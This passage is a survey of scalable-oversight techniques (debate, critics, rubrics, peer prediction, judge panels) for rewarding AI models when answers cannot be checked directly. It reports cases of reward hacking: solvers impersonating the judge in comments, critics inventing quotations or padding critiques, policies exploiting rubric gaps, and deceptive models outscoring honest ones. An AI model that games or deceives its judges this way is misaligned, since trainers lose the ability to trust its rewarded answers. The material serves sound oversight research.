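Early experiments with debate had mixed results, partly because they gave the judge different amounts of information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recount that Khan and others found clear gains in 2024 when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see. Debate helped less in a 2024 study by Kenton and others, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping it to check an argument. Also in 2024, Arnesen and others found that training models to win debates made the judge more accurate.

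In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The paper also claims that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions that the debate did not cover, but its statistical test of that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, gives a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect.

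A judge who picks the right one of two answers 57.6% of the time has a J of about 2 × 0.576 − 1 = 0.15. A policy could still learn from this judge, though slowly, if the judge's mistakes were random.

Model judges were less predictable. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

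Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their version, one model answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model that can see the whole problem judges whether the answer is right. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, compared with when only the answering model argued for its answer. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

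| Task | Answerer and critic | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, although it was better at solving the problems. The judges in those pairs also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a trainer could test for both weaknesses on questions with known answers before relying on a debate.

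Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The honest debater can always locate the lie in the example of the 1,000 numbers, but not in an obfuscated argument. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater can work out which one. The honest debater may have good evidence that the conclusion is false. But when the judge asks where the error is, the debater can only guess, and 99 times out of 100 the judge will find nothing wrong with the step it names.

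Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied to this objection in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator states how likely each one is to be true, without having to find the false one, and the prover can then dispute the estimates.

In a simplified version, the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. A prover who disputes a random step gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so a prover who cannot locate the error gains nothing on average by disputing. The judge can still see that an argument with 100 such steps probably contains a mistake.

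The protocol can also work against an honest prover. Suppose a proof is sound, but the estimator gives each of its 100 steps only a 99% chance of being correct. The prover gains just 0.01 by disputing any one estimate, but together the small errors make the conclusion look unreliable. The honest prover therefore needs an argument that holds up when the estimates are slightly wrong, and we don't know how many hard questions have such an argument.

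### Training with a critic

Helping a judge score a fixed set of answers is easier than helping it score answers from a policy that is learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a single model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

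Accuracy peaked at 72.6% when the judge worked alone, 74.7% with the critic, and 77.3% when the model trained on correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The difference was larger after the peak. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete. With a real critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which is useful to a trainer who has no labels and so cannot tell when to stop.

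Part of the stability may come from the training settings rather than the critic. The run with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver, so each step put less pressure on the judge.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect, since critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up nitpicking as much as critics told to attack.

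Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and others in which training with a critic also made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training normally leads players to fool the judge unless something restricts them. Both experiments used mathematics, where a judge can recompute a disputed step, which may not be possible for questions about policy or medical care.

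### Splitting a question into parts

A judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to check its parts. Suppose a model calculates how long a water tank will supply a village:

1. 400 people use 50 litres a day each, which makes 20,000 litres a day.
2. The tank measures 10 by 5 by 4 metres, so its volume is 200 cubic metres.
3. 200 cubic metres is 20,000 litres.
4. The water will last one day.

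A critic only has to point to step 3. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the tank holds 200,000 litres and the water will last ten days. The judge can confirm this without knowing anything else about water supply.

Splitting the question helps much less when the mistake is spread over many steps. Suppose the answer is the product of ten estimates, each 10% too high, and the judge accepts any estimate within 15% of the most likely value. Every step passes, but the result is 1.1¹⁰ times the correct value, or about 2.6 times. To catch this, the judge has to check the final answer in some other way. For example, the judge could compare an estimate of how long a full tank will last with how long the last one did.

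There is little direct evidence on decomposition as a training reward. Kenton and colleagues asked the solver to present its work in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary unaided judge and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. But the judge still scored the answer as a whole, so the experiment did not test a system in which separate judges check separate parts.

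According to Elasky and colleagues, studies by Saunders and others in 2022 and McAleese and others in 2024 found that critiques written by models trained to find faults helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The models also reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and others found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so a stronger critic doesn't necessarily keep up with a stronger policy.

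Finding an error and convincing the judge of it are also different skills. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A critic trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, possibly because the judge rarely changed its verdict or its votes were too noisy to learn from.

A critic may even learn to stop looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse an auditor that earns R for catching a wrong answer, pays c for each check, and loses f if the answer it checked was right. Checking pays, on average, only while the share of right answers is below

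(R − c) / (R + f)

With R = 1, c = 0.1 and f = 0.2, the limit is 0.9/1.2, or 75%. Once more than three-quarters of the answers are right, training discourages the auditor from checking, and the answering model can again gain reward from wrong answers. A heavier penalty on the answering model does not raise the limit, because that penalty is not in the formula. It only reduces how often the auditor must check to deter mistakes.

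Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a program adjust both models' rewards during training. On programming problems, this reduced confident wrong answers by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. But the program has to estimate how well the pair is doing, and that is much easier with code, which a trainer can run, than with questions nobody can answer.

### Written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A judge then marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is

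r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose somebody asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 0.7 to advice to ask a pharmacist, 0.7 to naming an alternative, and 0.3 to plain language. The judge decides whether the answer meets each of these four criteria, which is a narrower question than how good the answer is overall. An answer that meets everything except naming an alternative earns 2.0/2.7, or about 0.74.

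In the version that worked best, the judge reads the rubric but gives a single overall mark. The table shows results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, after training on other conversations from the same set.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, without help | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
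| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

For a question whose answer nobody knows, the relevant figure is 32.0%, which is still well above the unaided judge's result. However, the rubric cannot add facts that its author didn't have. Gunjal and colleagues also used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge in both training and their main evaluations, so some of the gains may come from learning that judge's preferences.

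Later experiments with a second judge showed that this does happen. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the same test answers. Scores from both judges rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

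Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of reward hacking. One is that the judge misapplies the rubric. Among the criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy according to the training judge, they measured the share that three leading models all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or accepted content that was only roughly on the right topic.

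The other cause is the rubric, and a better judge cannot remove it. After the policy was trained with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

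About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other faults it should avoid. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include far more easily than every false statement it might make. In the ibuprofen example, an answer could meet all four criteria and then recommend a dangerous dose without losing any reward. These preferences are the opinions of language models, but they fit the finding that the trained policy's answers contained more incorrect claims.

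Yang and colleagues address this by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. The same criteria are used for all the answers in a group. With half the criteria left out, the average score given by the stronger judge late in training was 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% under the full rubric, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%. The science scores still fell by 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Random omission also cannot penalise a false statement that no criterion covers.

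*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so they can see when a policy starts to exploit each one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide, without a stronger judge, when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, collect its answers, and measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises while the policy is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of when the three leading models' rubric score peaked. Since that score depends on the rubric, the signal is of little use for detecting faults the rubric leaves out.

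### Penalising contradictions

Two answers that contradict each other cannot both be right, so a trainer can penalise the pair without knowing which is wrong. *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI* (ryan_greenblatt, 2021), a forum post, suggests rewarding answers that a copy of the same model considers truthful, and perhaps training another model to write questions that expose inconsistencies. Greenblatt expected the answers to sound more truthful to the model, but wasn't sure that they would be more truthful. The post contains no experiments, and few published tests seem to use contradiction penalties as the only training reward.

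Checking answers for consistency leaves many mistakes undetected. If a judge asks a model whether event A came before B, whether B came before C, and whether A came before C, the model can give eight combinations of yes and no. Only two are contradictory (yes, yes, no and no, no, yes). The other six pass the check, although only one is right. Even a model that gets the whole order backwards is consistent. Asking more questions rules out more combinations, but it cannot expose a false account whose parts fit together, and a model can avoid contradictions by being vague.

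### Predicting another model's answer

Peer prediction rewards an answer for the information it gives about somebody else's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source earns

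log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Take yes-or-no questions on which two models are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and suppose the expert has no idea of the answer. The models agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An honest source therefore moves the expert's probability for the matching answer from 0.5 to 0.68. Its average reward, using natural logarithms, is

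0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ +0.07

If the source says the opposite of what it believes and the expert believes it, the two probabilities that weight the logarithms are swapped, and the average reward is about −0.21. Answering by coin toss gives about −0.07. Honesty gives the highest average reward, and the reward can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

Now suppose both models learned the same myths from the same websites, so on another set of questions they agree 90% of the time and are usually wrong. By the same formula, a source that repeats the myth earns about +0.37, more than five times as much as the honest source with independent errors. A source that had learned the truth and reported it would earn about −1.39. If the expert already knew the myth and expected the target to repeat it, repeating it would earn nothing, but telling the truth would still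 lose reward because it would make the expert's prediction worse. Peer prediction rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it helps only where the models' beliefs tend towards the truth.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains on average by lying if all the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that the models and the expert share the same starting expectations about the answers. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large, varied groups. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies.

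In the main training test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. The model regained most of the lost accuracy and did better than a model trained on scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the method mainly restored answers the model could give before the deceptive training. The peer-prediction scores came from a fixed set of answers, so the model had little chance to learn to exploit them.

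In a group of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones under peer prediction once at least two of the models were deceptive. This happened less readily with a weaker expert. A large expert also did badly in a test on ordinary answers from models mostly smaller than itself. Its peer-prediction scores had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with +0.19 for a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and +0.24 for a large model used as a plain judge. Average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

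### Panels of judges

A trainer can also combine several judges. With human judges, Carro and colleagues got their best result from a vote weighted by the judges, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their panels of language models became significantly more accurate after the debate, even with more members. On panels of similar models, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true on more varied panels.

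Shared mistakes limit what a panel can add. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. A hundred such judges would be worth about 4.6, and adding more would never raise this above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

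Choosing better models doesn't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Even a different type of judge may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the models built specifically for such decisions.

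### Which errors stay in the reward

The methods remove different mistakes, so a trainer has to consider which ones the policy is likely to make.

| Method | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A false claim that the opponent can find and the judge can check | Flaws that neither debater can locate, and false objections that convince the judge |
| Splitting into parts | A mistake in one part | Small errors that add up, or a bad way of splitting the question |
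| Trained critic | Errors that the critic recognises and can explain | Errors that the critic shares, and faults it invents |
| Rubric | Omissions that the author thought of | False statements that no criterion covers |
| Contradiction penalty | Answers that conflict | False answers that fit together |
| Peer prediction | Lies and careless answers, when most other models are honest | Mistakes that the models share |

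The scoring errors that remain with a rubric are probably the easiest for a policy to exploit, because it can add text to an answer without penalty. A critic could point out the dangerous dose in the ibuprofen answer, so a rubric and a critic together should work better than a rubric alone. Critics typically err by inventing a fault, which makes the judge reject a correct answer. That tends to do less harm than accepting a wrong one, unless the critic objects to the same correct answer every time.

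Combining methods helps much less when all the models share the same error. If the answering model, critic and judge all learned the same false claim, the critic is unlikely to flag it, the rubric may require it, and the answers will agree with one another. A person who has seen evidence not available to any of the models, such as a patient's test results or an unpublished measurement, may correct more of these errors than ten more models would.
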